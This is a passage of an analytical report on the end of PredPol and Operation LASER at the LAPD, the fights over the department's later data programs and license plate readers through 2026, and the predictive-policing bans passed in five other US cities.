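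Even if the cost was real, the LAPD could have paid it. According to Flynn, the department's budget was over a billion dollars, so the projected cost was less than a tenth of 1 percent of it. The pandemic forced Moore to decide what to cut, and by then PredPol was easy to give up. The department could not show that the program reduced crime, other cities had dropped it, and each discussion of it brought more protesters and signatures. The coalition did much to make PredPol politically harder to keep.

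But six months before the memo, the LAPD had kept PredPol, with the Commission's approval, despite opposition from more than 400 academics and a room full of protesters. Without the pandemic, the program might well have continued under the new rules, at least until the department had to renew its arrangement with the company. The coalition's organizing helped make PredPol expendable, but the budget crisis best explains why it ended in April 2020. The evidence that the coalition ended PredPol is therefore weaker than the evidence that it ended LASER.

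### Discontinued, never banned

Chief Moore ended both programs. The City Council passed no ordinance against predictive policing, and the Police Commission never ordered the LAPD to stop forecasting crime.

Moore also made it clear that the department was not giving up the idea, telling the Commission in April 2020 that he would look at other systems crime analysts had for finding where crime occurred. The day before, the LAPD had published a handbook on "data-informed community policing" that activists had been waiting for. By July the coalition was objecting to the handbook's section on "Offender-Based Programs". Its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data Driven Policing* argued that the person-based approach had returned only 15 months after the department gave up the bulletins.

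The coalition's MoveOn petition asked the LAPD to rescind both programs, and the petition's page now has a notice declaring victory. The department stopped using both but remained free to buy another forecasting program.

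## Los Angeles after 2020: new data programs and the fight over license plate readers

In April 2020, the month it dropped PredPol, the LAPD launched a program called Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. The program is a set of methods rather than software, and covers how each police Area collects information, chooses problems to work on and judges the results. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition saw it as Operation LASER under another name and kept requesting records about it. By 2026 the main dispute over police data in the city was about license plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing vehicles, with the time and place, in a searchable database.

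### How the 2020 program works

Ten LAPD officers, detectives and sergeants wrote the program's guidebook, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). Its three goals are to increase trust between police and the public, reduce crime and give victims more help. The program uses information from 911 calls, investigators' reports, the crime tip line and other channels the department already had.

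Officers work through a problem in four steps: scanning, analysis, response and assessment (SARA). If thefts from cars rise around a park, an officer notes the pattern, then walks the area, talks to residents and checks crime reports to find the cause. The response might be foot patrols, work with a youth organization, or surveillance and arrests. Afterward the officer checks whether calls and crime reports have fallen and whether residents have noticed a difference. The project form must also identify the "clients", meaning the people officers deal with directly and anyone else with an interest in the outcome.

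Each Area has an intelligence center that chooses places, called Neighborhood Engagement Areas, for extra attention. The LAPD defines these as locations where crime has increased over the past year, according to *Neighborhood Engagement Areas (NEAs)*, an entry in the online guide to the coalition's research. Larger Community Safety Operations Centers do similar work for whole sections of the city.

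Commanders are supposed to answer for public opinion and fair treatment as much as for crime statistics. Under LASER and PredPol, the department had counted the hours patrol cars spent in a box. The new measure depends heavily on who answers the surveys. The guidebook cites ELUCD, the polling platform the Inspector General reviewed in 2019, for its claim that most residents were satisfied with the police. The coalition objected that ELUCD kept its methods secret and usually reached people through phones and computers with location tracking turned on. This approach would leave out people without such devices, and people who distrust the police are probably less likely to answer.

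### What the program kept

The department presented the program as an answer to its critics. The guidebook acknowledges that strategies based only on suppression often leave neighborhoods "feeling over-policed, singled out, and unnerved". It also credits the department's data-driven methods for ten years of falling homicides. This is the same before-and-after reasoning that had failed to show that LASER worked. The guidebook's history of crime analysis goes back to the 2009 federal grants that led to LASER but doesn't name the program. Detective David Gamero, who helped write the guidebook, had presented LASER's early results in 2013.

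The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argued in its July 2020 letter to the Police Commission that the new "Offender-Based Programs" were a broader form of the Chronic Offender Program. *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP)*, another entry in the online guide, makes the same argument about DICFP as a whole.

| | LASER and PredPol | Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Zones that analysts drew around gun crime, and boxes that software chose for each shift | Neighborhood Engagement Areas, where crime has risen over the past year |
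| People | About twelve Chronic Offenders in each Area, ranked by points | People on parole or probation, with warrants, or with past convictions |
| Analysis | Small teams in the Areas, using Palantir | Intelligence centers, which the coalition says also use Palantir |
| Measures of success | Crime counts and dosage | Crime counts and surveys of public trust |

The coalition is largely right about places. Analysts still use crime reports to mark an area for attention, as they did under LASER. The main change is that the LAPD no longer uses a company's software to rank thousands of boxes for each shift. The guidebook calls its hot spots "micro geographic locations" and cites research on them as recent. The coalition found that this research dated from 2011 or earlier and that people involved in LASER and PredPol had been consulted on it. The ideas could still be sound even though they were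 old.

The answer is more mixed for people. The coalition's description of the new program includes neither LASER's bulletins nor its points for police contact, so repeated stops would no longer raise someone's ranking. But the new criteria cover far more people than a list of twelve, and a single old conviction can be enough to meet them.

The guidebook cited a Justice Department report for its claim that "targeted supervision" of people with arrest records reduces reoffending. The coalition also checked this source, and pointed out that it only gives rearrest rates for people released from prison and has no findings on whether police attention lowers them. That is a serious flaw in the LAPD's case, since the claim was its justification for keeping a person-based program.

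The letter's claims about deaths are weaker. It links eight of the 13 people the LAPD killed between March and October 2016 to LASER, the operations centers "and/or" gang suppression. A category that broad would include many shootings that had nothing to do with data.

The coalition demanded that the Police Commission halt the program, cancel the department's contract with Palantir, and end all policing based on listed offenders or marked locations. The Commission did not do so.

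### Police data and displacement

In November 2021 the coalition published a longer study, *Automating Banishment*, based on the LAPD's internal records. It argues that police data serves landowners and developers, because when police mark a poor neighborhood as dangerous, they give landlords, developers and city agencies a reason to remove the people who live or do business there. The coalition calls this removal "banishment."

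Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* reported that the released documents showed that LASER and PredPol reinforced existing racial bias, for instance in decisions to patrol neighborhoods with more Black and Latino residents. Bhuiyan's *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* (*Guardian*, 2021) found that the replacement shared many of the old programs' flaws.

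The argument about land has three steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one. The first is that police used data to choose properties and then tried to change who used them. The Inspector General's 2019 audit supports this, since it describes department materials that suggested evictions as a remedy at LASER's Anchor Points. The coalition also names the Alexandria, a downtown hotel with low-income residents, as an Anchor Point.

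The second step is that these measures displaced people. There are few records of this, because the LAPD's database generally left out evictions and permit changes. An eviction at any Anchor Point could have gone unrecorded, so the missing records don't show that the department displaced no one, but the coalition also can't say how many people lost homes or businesses.

The third step is the claim that development was the purpose, or at least the main result. The coalition's best evidence is its map of hot spots from 2015 and 2018. The spots lined the borders of Skid Row, with none inside, and the coalition concluded that police were marking where Skid Row residents were not welcome. But LASER's analysts favored busy commercial streets when they drew zones, which could also explain the pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare areas with similar gun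 crime but different land prices and see whether police more often marked those where prices were rising.

The LAPD guidebook's model for policing poor neighborhoods is the Community Safety Partnership, which since 2011 has assigned officers to public housing developments such as Jordan Downs and Nickerson Gardens to run youth programs and get to know families. The LAPD says these developments went from crime areas to "safe havens". The coalition objects to the guidebook's advice on designing buildings and grounds to prevent crime. It says this approach strips trees and plants from public housing so that police can see better.

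### The officers' photographs

In March 2023 the coalition launched Watch the Watchers, a website where anyone could search the names, photographs and serial numbers of more than 9,000 LAPD officers. The coalition said the site would help residents monitor the police. Ben Camacho, a Los Angeles journalist, had requested the photographs from the city under the Public Records Act and sued to get them. After handing them over, the city discovered that the files included officers in undercover assignments.

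In April 2023 the city sued Camacho and the coalition to make them return the files and take down the photographs. Hundreds of officers brought claims against the city for exposing them, and the city tried to make Camacho and the coalition pay part of any damages. The city's legal position was weak because the US Supreme Court has repeatedly protected people who publish truthful information that the government gave them. In June 2024 the city settled and agreed to pay $300,000 toward the defendants' legal fees, and the photographs stayed public.

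The officers had a real grievance, because appearing in a searchable database of faces may endanger undercover officers, and the officers had no part in the city's mistake. The coalition's list of public employees who carry guns and can arrest people is different from a secret list of residents whom those employees suspect, though critics could say that the coalition was building the kind of database it opposed. The coalition still teaches people to use records requests. Its August 2026 general meeting covered the history of these requests in its campaigns and how to file one, according to its *Weekly Update 8/24* (2026).

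### How the license plate readers work

A license plate reader photographs every plate that passes, and software turns the image into text. The system stores the plate number with the date, time, place and a photograph of the vehicle. It can also photograph cars parked in open driveways.

Police use the system for live alerts and for searches of past records. The software compares each plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that are stolen, connected to a crime, or linked to a missing person, and shows any match on the patrol car's computer. A detective can also enter a plate and see where cameras recorded it, up to two years back for most of the LAPD's cameras. The department keeps the data for five years. If a car passes several cameras each day, two years of records could show where the driver works, worships and spends the night, whether or not the driver has ever been a suspect.

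By July 2026 the department had almost 2,000 cameras from three companies, according to Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). (ALPR stands for automated license plate reader.)

| Company | Cameras | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Axon Enterprise | About 1,500 inside patrol cars | Ten-year contract, to July 31, 2026 |
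| Motorola Solutions | 160 on poles, 140 on patrol car roofs, 7 on trailers | Five-year contract, to June 2027 |
| Flock Safety | 138 on poles | Three-year memorandum signed in June 2023 |

The cameras on poles are mostly in places where someone offered to pay for them. Two City Council districts funded 139 of the 298, and the Los Angeles Police Foundation bought 49 with donations from homeowners' associations. Flock lent 50 to Pacific Palisades after the fire of January 2025. The police bought the other 60 with a federal homeland security grant. As a result, 100 of the cameras are in the Devonshire Area in the San Fernando Valley and only three are in Newton, where LASER began. Patrol cars, however, carry cameras everywhere, and Newton was the first Area to get roof-mounted ones.

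The Inspector General, Matthew Barragan, reported that the department did not use plate data for predictive policing or forecasts of any kind. The coalition has reasons to be skeptical. Under LASER, analysts searched plate reader records through Palantir when they compiled a file on someone. Department policy still allows the use of plate data for "situational awareness operations", and officers can choose "crime analysis" as a reason for searching the Motorola system. This doesn't show that the LAPD is forecasting crime with plate data, but the rules would make it easy to start.

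### What two months of alerts produced

In August and September 2025 the cameras read 210.6 million plates, about 3.5 million a day in a city of around four million people. The Inspector General could track what officers did next only for the Axon cameras inside patrol cars, because the system for the roof-mounted cameras did not record officers' actions.

The Axon cameras produced about 50,000 alerts, many of them repeats because several patrol cars scanned the same plate at the same scene. The alerts covered 5,911 different plates. Officers recorded no action or left the entry blank for 4,575 of these plates. Police recovered 337 stolen vehicles, and 68 stops led to 74 arrests, mostly for taking vehicles. Nine alerts led to chases.

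Cmdr. Randy Goddard of the LAPD called the readers "a proven public safety tool". Recovering five or six stolen cars a day benefits their owners, but the review did not estimate how many of these cars police would have found without the cameras, and its data was too messy to measure any effect on crime.

The review also found 161 cases in which officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but later learned that the car was not stolen. The usual cause was an out-of-date hot list. The LAPD's manual entries expire after three days, but a plate stays on the state list until the agency that entered it removes it, and the county sheriff's entries have no expiration date. Someone who gets a stolen car back can therefore drive it for days with a plate that still sets off alerts.

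A mistake of this kind can be dangerous because officers may make a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, draw their weapons and order people out of the car. Of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, 46 were high-risk. The review does not show how many of the 161 cars officers stopped before they learned of the error, so it does not establish the claim in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* that police had pulled over 161 innocent people. The LAPD replied that errors generally came from delays outside its control, such as another police agency's failure to clear a plate.

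The false alerts the Inspector General counted came from Axon cameras, which the LAPD kept using, although 404 Media connected the alerts to the department's break with Flock. The faulty lists would produce the same errors with any company's equipment.

### Who could see the data

The objection about immigration enforcement moved officials most. California law bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In October 2025, University of Washington researchers reported that a Flock pilot program had let federal agencies search local police data without the local agencies' knowledge. Federal agencies had also searched San Francisco's data, according to *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026). Several places, including Santa Cruz, Mountain View and South Pasadena, canceled their Flock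 contracts.

The Inspector General found no sign that federal agencies had searched the LAPD's data, but the department's safeguards were too weak to rule out such searches. The LAPD's 2023 memorandum with Flock let the company keep recordings and use them for any purpose. A second memorandum, which covered the cameras lent to Pacific Palisades for a six-month term from January 2025, made the LAPD the owner of the data but allowed Flock to analyze it once it was anonymous. The City Attorney's signature line on that memorandum was still blank.

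The biggest gap involved the Axon cameras in patrol cars. Axon's system cannot search by plate number alone, so officers used Flock's application to search the plates the cameras had read. No written agreement covered this arrangement, and the department could not say how much of the data Flock could see.

In July 2025, the LAPD checked its own searches for the words "ICE" and "immigration" and found none. This check would miss an officer who searched as a favor to a federal agent but entered only a case number and an ordinary offense. The department also shares data with 15 other California police agencies and did not inspect their searches.

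In 2020, the California State Auditor examined plate readers at the LAPD and three other agencies and advised the LAPD to write data safeguards into its vendor contracts. The Inspector General repeated the advice six years later. In 2023, Michel Moore, then chief, had announced plans to increase the number of cameras on poles by half in each of the next two years.

### The Flock contract lapses

On July 11, 2026, one day after the date on the Inspector General's review, the LAPD announced it had stopped working with Flock. Officials said the contract had expired that day, although the Inspector General gave June as the end of the 2023 memorandum. Chief Jim McDonnell said plate readers were valuable for finding violent offenders and stolen cars but needed strong privacy protections. Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026) reported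 that Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, wanted more protection for the data Flock collected.

The Police Commission took up the review on July 14 and approved all of the Inspector General's recommendations. According to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026), immigrant rights and civil liberties advocates had criticized Flock over possible federal access. The main recommendation was to suspend new cameras and contracts, from any company, until the department had heard from the public and reassessed its vendors and data practices. Others were to require annual audits and Commission approval of every future vendor agreement, even those involving no money.

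The vote did not turn off any of the cameras that Axon and Motorola supplied, and Flock's 138 cameras made up only about 7 percent of the total. Barajas (2026) reported in *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* that by July 23 the LAPD was negotiating a new contract with Flock.

The coalition had demanded an end to all police use of plate readers in its July 2020 letter, long before Flock became a national controversy. But fear of federal immigration raids, cancellations in other cities, and the Inspector General's findings about contracts better explain the events of 2026. The coalition's earlier campaigns may have made commissioners quicker to ask for an audit, though no direct evidence shows this. The officials wanted to improve the contract, while the coalition opposed having one at all.

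### The coalition turns to real-time crime centers

On July 30, the Inspector General held a *Public Listening Session* (2026) on plate readers over Zoom, and took written comments until August 6. The coalition kept going to the Commission's meetings, and on August 18 it accused officials there of "continued lies" about the readers.

The coalition was also widening its campaign. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026) describes a meeting on the history of data-driven policing, where members discussed extending the fight to real-time crime centers. Police staff in these centers watch live information from many sources and pass it to officers on the street. The coalition calls them "spy hubs" fed by plate readers and other live data. On August 29, it met with the group Media Justice and organizations from across Southern California to compare campaigns.

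This makes sense as a response to how police technology has changed. PredPol predicted where a car might be stolen in the next 12 hours, while a plate reader shows where a particular car is now. A law against forecasting software would not cover a real-time center, even if police used it to watch the same neighborhoods and people. But a live feed is easier to defend to the public, because a hot list alert sometimes leads to a stolen car, while a PredPol box almost never had a crime in it.

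### The Axon pilot

On September 22, ten weeks after voting to suspend new cameras and contracts, the Police Commission approved a contract with Axon for a three-month pilot. Axon would put 30 plate readers on streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley, in neighborhoods including Encino, Tarzana and Woodland Hills. The pilot would be free for the city, as PredPol was in its last years in Los Angeles. *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (2026), an article in a trade publication, described the agreement as enabling hundreds of devices, which suggests how large the program might become after the trial.

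The approval may have broken the Commission's own suspension, depending on how one reads the suspension's conditions. The public had been able to comment, and the LAPD had written what Gialamas called a "considerably more restrictive and accountable operating model". But no one outside the department had audited how it and other agencies had used the data, and critics wanted such an audit before any new cameras.

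The City Council can review and veto the Commission's decisions. On October 6 it voted 10–4 to review the pilot, on a motion by Councilmember Hugo Soto-Martínez and Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson. MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reported that Bob Blumenfield, whose district would get the cameras, did not want to delay a project long in preparation. He offered to examine the policy separately.

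Gialamas told the Council that the system had no facial recognition, audio recording or "person-focused analytics". Ubicquia, the subcontractor that would install the cameras, advertises software that can identify pedestrians as well as vehicles and plates. Both can be true if the LAPD leaves those features off, so the protection depends on the contract and on someone checking that it is followed.

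The department promised that the city would own all the data, that Axon could not use it for other purposes, and that fewer officers would have access. On October 16 McDonnell sent the new rules to the whole department. Four days later the Council's Public Safety Committee still voted 3–2 to recommend a veto, according to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). Nithya Raman and Curren Price voted with Soto-Martínez. John Lee and Traci Park, whose two districts had paid for 139 of the city's existing cameras, voted against.

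The full Council voted on October 27. Soto-Martínez wanted to send the pilot back to the Commission until there was an independent audit of past use by the LAPD and outside agencies, a rule that the Commission would oversee data sharing, and tighter limits on how many employees could use the system. These were demands for reform, and the cameras could have gone up once they were met. MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) reports Eunisses Hernandez's argument that colleagues who condemned federal immigration policy were expanding surveillance that could endanger the same families. Park answered that the cameras did not identify drivers or record immigration status, that they made communities such as Pacific Palisades safer, and that the LAPD needed them because it was struggling to hire and keep officers.

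The Council voted 9–6 for the veto. A veto needed ten votes, Rainey (2026) reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, so the pilot went ahead. Blumenfield, Lee, Park, Adrin Nazarian, Monica Rodriguez and Harris-Dawson opposed the veto. Harris-Dawson had helped bring the matter before the Council three weeks earlier, and his vote would have been enough to send it back. Lee asked the Commission to audit the pilot before making it permanent or expanding it. Because the trial lasts three months, such a decision could come no earlier than late January 2027.

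On December 8 the Council voted 13–1 to reject a separate and much larger Axon contract, worth nearly $259 million, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council Rejects 10-Year, $259M Contract With Axon Amid Labor Concerns* (2026). The Commission had approved the ten-year agreement for body cameras, Tasers, in-car video and other technology in September. The previous contract, which covered the plate readers in about 1,500 patrol cars, had expired on July 31. Council members objected to a pilot program for AI-assisted call-taking and dispatch. Representatives of two unions said the city already had about 130 vacancies for dispatchers, and Hernandez argued that the program could take away dispatchers' jobs. Gialamas replied that trained people would still answer every 911 call. The Council cannot amend such a contract, so Harris-Dawson asked the Commission to remove the dispatch provision and send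 the rest back within a week.

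## Cities that banned predictive policing by law

The Los Angeles police chief ended both programs, but a later chief could start new ones. Between June 2020 and November 2021, five American cities passed laws restricting predictive policing along with facial recognition. Oakland, New Orleans and Bellingham, Washington, banned predictive policing software outright. Santa Cruz and Pittsburgh banned it unless the city council approves it, and both made that approval hard to get.

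### Santa Cruz

Santa Cruz was PredPol's home city and one of its first customers. In 2011, police there began testing a program that marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet, the size used in Los Angeles, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The police stopped using PredPol in 2017, about three years before the city council voted to ban predictive policing.

Justin Cummings, the city's first Black mayor, introduced both bans after speaking on a 2019 panel about surveillance held by the local chapter of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to the activist group Oakland Privacy. Nearly 400 residents signed an ACLU petition. The supporters listed by the ACLU of Northern California ranged from national civil rights groups to a local campaign for sustainable transportation. The council passed the ordinance 7–0 on June 23, 2020, four weeks after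 police killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. *Was It Racist?*, an article in the local weekly Good Times, reported that the same afternoon the council set up two groups to review police policy and voted to fly the Black Lives Matter flag every July.

PredPol also backed the ordinance. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, wrote that any agency using technology should ensure it does not lead to "racially inequitable outcomes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The ordinance included such a test, so a company that thought its product could pass had little to lose from the law.

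The Santa Cruz Municipal Code's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) allows the city council to approve predictive software by resolution if it finds that the software "meets scientifically validated and peer reviewed research", protects everyone's civil rights and liberties, and will not perpetuate bias. PredPol could have made a case on the research, since its founders had published a randomized trial in a scientific journal. It would have been much harder to show that the software would not perpetuate bias, because the founders' own Indianapolis study had estimated a racial gap in patrols.

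Any resident, or anyone injured by a violation, can ask a court to enforce the ordinance, but must first give the city written notice and 90 days to correct the problem. If the city corrects it, it only has to post a notice on its website. The ordinance doesn't provide for damages, so a department that quietly bought forecasting software would risk little more than an order to stop. Staff who receive an unrequested forecast comply with the ordinance if they log it and publish that they received it within 30 days. The city had not amended the ordinance by November 2025, and there is no report of the council approving any software under it.

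### Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh's law followed a predictive policing pilot and the arrest of protesters. When Councilman Corey O'Connor introduced the bill in August 2020, the police said they were not using predictive software or facial recognition, according to StateScoop, a government technology news site. But court records showed they had identified a suspect from a Black Lives Matter protest in June through JNET, a photo database with facial recognition that Pennsylvania runs for its police agencies.

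O'Connor's draft, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances* (2020), required the public safety department to get council approval before using predictive policing technology or information that another agency had produced with it. The council would have to find that the technology "poses no risk" to residents' civil rights and liberties, a standard that hardly any police tool could meet if the council took it literally. The draft exempted gunshot detectors, body cameras and fixed security cameras. It let people sue the city for damages.

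On September 2, a handful of computer scientists asked the council for a full ban instead. *Pittsburgh City Council told facial recognition bill should be stronger* (Davidson, 2020) names one of them as David Widder, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied the ethics of police algorithms. The bill that passed on September 22 was looser than the draft in one respect, because it let the public safety director authorize either technology for up to 90 days without council approval if the director believes that nothing else can prevent or respond to imminent death, injury, or major property damage or loss. That is a long time for an emergency, and the exception covers property loss, which PredPol forecast.

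Eight members voted for the bill and one abstained. Ricky Burgess, who represented several heavily Black neighborhoods, voted yes but called it "a Pinocchio bill", according to the local newsroom PublicSource. He said police would keep using facial recognition through JNET, which the bill did not cover. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pittsburgh City Council introduces police facial recognition, predictive policing ban* had reported that O'Connor was unsure whether a city could legally forbid a state-run system. Burgess's objection is strong on facial recognition but weaker on predictive policing, for which police had no equivalent state system. There is no report that the council has since approved a forecasting system or repealed the law.

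### New Orleans

New Orleans had more experience with person-based prediction than the other four. Palantir, whose software Los Angeles police used in Operation LASER, had given the city a free program that was supposed to predict which residents were most likely to commit gun crimes. The city stopped using it in 2018. New Orleans also had forecasting software from Motorola and a program of Mayor LaToya Cantrell's that identified "high-risk" residents.

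The local group Eye on Surveillance worked with Councilman Jason Williams on an ordinance, which he introduced in July 2020. It would have required approval and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, and it would have banned license plate readers. Council members and the mayor's staff objected. By the time Eye on Surveillance rallied outside City Hall in October, officials were already removing the oversight rules, according to The Lens' *Groups urge City Council to pass limits on surveillance*. This left a ban on facial recognition, software that tracks people by features such as clothing, devices that imitate cell towers to intercept calls, and predictive policing.

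A month before the vote, The Lens, a nonprofit newsroom in the city, revealed that detectives had been getting state and federal agencies to run facial recognition searches for them, despite years of official denials. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known about the searches and asked for time to write a policy. The council passed the ordinance 6–1 in December 2020. The scandal concerned facial recognition, and predictive policing got little attention in the final debate.

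The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* quotes the ordinance's definition of predictive policing. The definition covers "predictive analytics software" that police use to predict information or trends about criminality, including who will commit crimes, who the victims will be, and where crimes will happen. It excludes software that collects or displays past crime statistics "for informational purposes". The ordinance barred officials from using the banned tools or information derived from them. It let police use unsolicited evidence from facial recognition and tracking software, but this exception did not cover predictions. It was unclear how the city would enforce the ban, or whether the ban covered the Motorola software and the mayor's program.

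The council reversed part of the ordinance within two years. The Lens' *Mayor Cantrell moves to reverse bans on facial recognition* (2022) reported that in February 2022 Cantrell proposed letting police use any surveillance technology, which could have included predictive software, to find people wanted for violent crimes. In July, during a rise in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition searches in violent crime investigations. POLICE Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported that the vote also allowed "other surveillance tools". Two weeks later the council added rules for facial recognition but dropped a plan to require a judge's approval. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* explains that the judges wanted to know more about the technology first.

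Police then broke the looser 2022 rules, which allowed facial recognition searches only in specific cases. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by a former officer, had more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city and sent police live alerts about people on its lists. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, calls this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance. In 2025 the council considered an ordinance to authorize the alerts. MediaJustice's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025), a campaign factsheet against that ordinance, reports that the alerts had continued for two years and lists the 2020 ban on predictive policing among the protections at risk. The ban on forecasting therefore seems to have outlasted the one on facial recognition, at least on paper. Project NOLA's alerts also suggest that police could get around it by receiving forecasts from a private group. Using those forecasts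 would be illegal under the 2020 text, but the ban could be enforced only if someone found out.

### Oakland

Oakland already had a 2018 surveillance law and a Privacy Advisory Commission of appointed residents that reviews police technology. Commission members, led by their chair, Brian Hofer, wrote the city's ban on predictive policing.

Minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2020) record a deputy police chief's warning in July that the ban on predictive policing could cover Ceasefire, a program that uses data to focus on the people most likely to be involved in violence. The deputy chief credited Ceasefire with a large fall in violent crime and with moving the department away from "wide-net policing". Commissioners also discussed a Forensic Logic search engine that ranks police records by how serious, recent and nearby the crimes were but does not forecast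 crime. The police removed some of its optional features from their proposal.

The final definition reflects these discussions. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) defines predictive policing technology as "computer algorithms that use preexisting data to forecast or predict" high-risk places or times, or people and groups likely to be connected to a crime. It excludes algorithms "used solely to visualize, chart, or map past criminal activity", and gives heat maps as an example. Ceasefire is probably allowed too, because the definition covers only algorithms, as long as people rather than software decide whom to approach.

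The council cited biased arrest data as its reason for the ban. That reason applies more to the Oakland drug simulation than to the vehicle crime forecasts in Los Angeles, which relied on victims' reports. The ban covers forecasts based on any kind of data.

The council passed the ordinance in January 2021 by eight votes to none. The ordinance gives the council no way to approve a banned tool. The city's surveillance law lets staff use unapproved technology in emergencies, but the ban applies regardless of the rest of the law.

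Oakland also gave its ban the strongest means of enforcement. Anyone can go to court to stop a violation, and a person subjected to a banned technology can claim at least $1,000 or $100 per day, whichever is greater. Someone police kept on a computer-generated list for 60 days could claim $6,000, and the city would also pay their legal fees. City employees can lose their jobs over a violation. Damages would be harder to win over a map like PredPol's, because a resident would have to show that a box on the map had subjected them personally to surveillance.

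By 2025 Oakland's dispute, like the one in Los Angeles, was about cameras rather than the ban on prediction. In December the council voted to expand the police camera network, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). The commission had voted 4–2 against the plan in October. Hofer and another member resigned soon afterward, saying that the city was increasingly emphasizing mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for April included a police report on CrimeTracer, the successor to the Forensic Logic search engine. CrimeTracer is made by SoundThinking, which took over PredPol's engineers and patents. The police say they use it to find records and people, which the ban allows, but using it to forecast crime would be illegal.

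### Bellingham

Voters in Bellingham, a city of about 97,000 people near the Canadian border, passed the ban themselves. The city had twice been offered police software through federal grants, which let it skip the usual public bidding. The first product, Intrado Beware in 2014, assigned residents threat scores based on public records and data bought from brokers. People turned up to object, and the council told police not to pursue it. In 2015 police proposed using a $21,213 grant for software that predicted the time and place of crimes. Residents said it could make racial profiling look legitimate. This time the council declined to vote, which left the mayor free to buy the software, according to *Predictive Policing Comes to Bellingham* by Alexander, a local lawyer who opposed it.

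In 2021 People First Bellingham put four initiatives on the ballot. One would ban facial recognition and predictive policing, and the others covered tenants, unions and hourly workers. The council formally opposed all four, according to the City of Bellingham. The ban passed with 57 percent of the vote, 16,560 to 12,405. *Policing landscape changes, Bellingham's Initiative 2 passes*, a report in the student newspaper The Western Front, quotes the ACLU of Washington supporting the ban. An organizer told the paper that the city had admitted using predictive software in the past.

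The definition of predictive policing technology in Bellingham Municipal Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers software that predicts information or trends about crime "in the present or future", including who is likely to commit it and where. Bellingham Municipal Code's *Prohibition on the city's acquisition or use of predictive policing technology* (2021) bars the city from acquiring or using such software, or contracting with anyone else to use it. If officials receive a prediction by accident, they must notify by registered mail each person it identifies. The specific exceptions in Bellingham Municipal Code's *Exceptions and safe harbors* (2021) concern facial recognition and the editing of recordings, not prediction.

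Under Bellingham Municipal Code's *Use of predictive policing technology in criminal or civil proceedings is unlawful* (2021), the city cannot use a banned prediction, or any evidence that came from one, in court. This helps enforce the ban by removing much of the reason to break it. The rule would matter more if police searched someone because of a score than if they drove through an area flagged by the software and arrested nobody.

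Washington's rules protected the initiative from amendment for its first two years. The council could have changed it after that but had not done so by November 2025.

### One hot-spot map under five laws

A police analyst might use an ordinary mapping program to shade each street by the number of robberies reported there over three months, and a commander might then spend the following week sending officers to the streets with the most robberies. No court has ruled on whether a ban on predictive policing covers this practice, so the answer depends on the wording of each law.

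Oakland's ban allows police to use a program that maps past robberies, and a commander can use the map to guess where the next ones will be. EFF and 16 other groups that supported the ban accepted this in a letter to the city council. EFF's *Community Support for the Privacy Advisory Commission's Proposed Amendments* (2020) explains that the commission excluded traditional heat maps from the ban during its review with the police. Using the program to project next month's robberies would be illegal.

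The map is probably legal in New Orleans as well, because an ordinary mapping program is not "predictive analytics software". An opponent could argue that a map used to assign patrols is not just "for informational purposes", but they would still have to show that the program predicted something.

Santa Cruz and Bellingham have no exception for maps, and their definitions depend on what police use the software for. A broad reading covers the software that made the map because the commander used the map to predict where robberies would happen, but a narrower reading excludes it because only the commander made a prediction. Santa Cruz's definition includes predictions about crime "in the past", which favors the broad reading, since a map of recorded crime is information about the past. Bellingham's voters approved a definition with "present" in place of "past", along with a sentence explaining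 that such software typically uses algorithms to sort through large data sets, which favors the narrower reading.

The Bellingham Police Department evidently reads the law narrowly. Its *2026-2036 Strategic Plan* (2025) includes a heat map of emergency calls and extends ten years of growth in calls to forecast 88,869 in 2036. The forecast is meant to show how many officers the city will need, not where to send them, but on a strict reading it comes closer than the map to what the law forbids. A court would probably avoid a reading that could make a staffing forecast illegal.

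Pittsburgh's draft had the broadest definition, covering "any programs, devices, hardware, or software" used to predict crime that has happened or has yet to happen. Under a strict reading, the council would have to approve the map.

| City | Adopted | Can officials make an exception? | Enforcement | The analyst's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz | June 2020, council 7–0 | Yes, the council can | Lawsuits for a court order, after 90 days' notice | Unclear |
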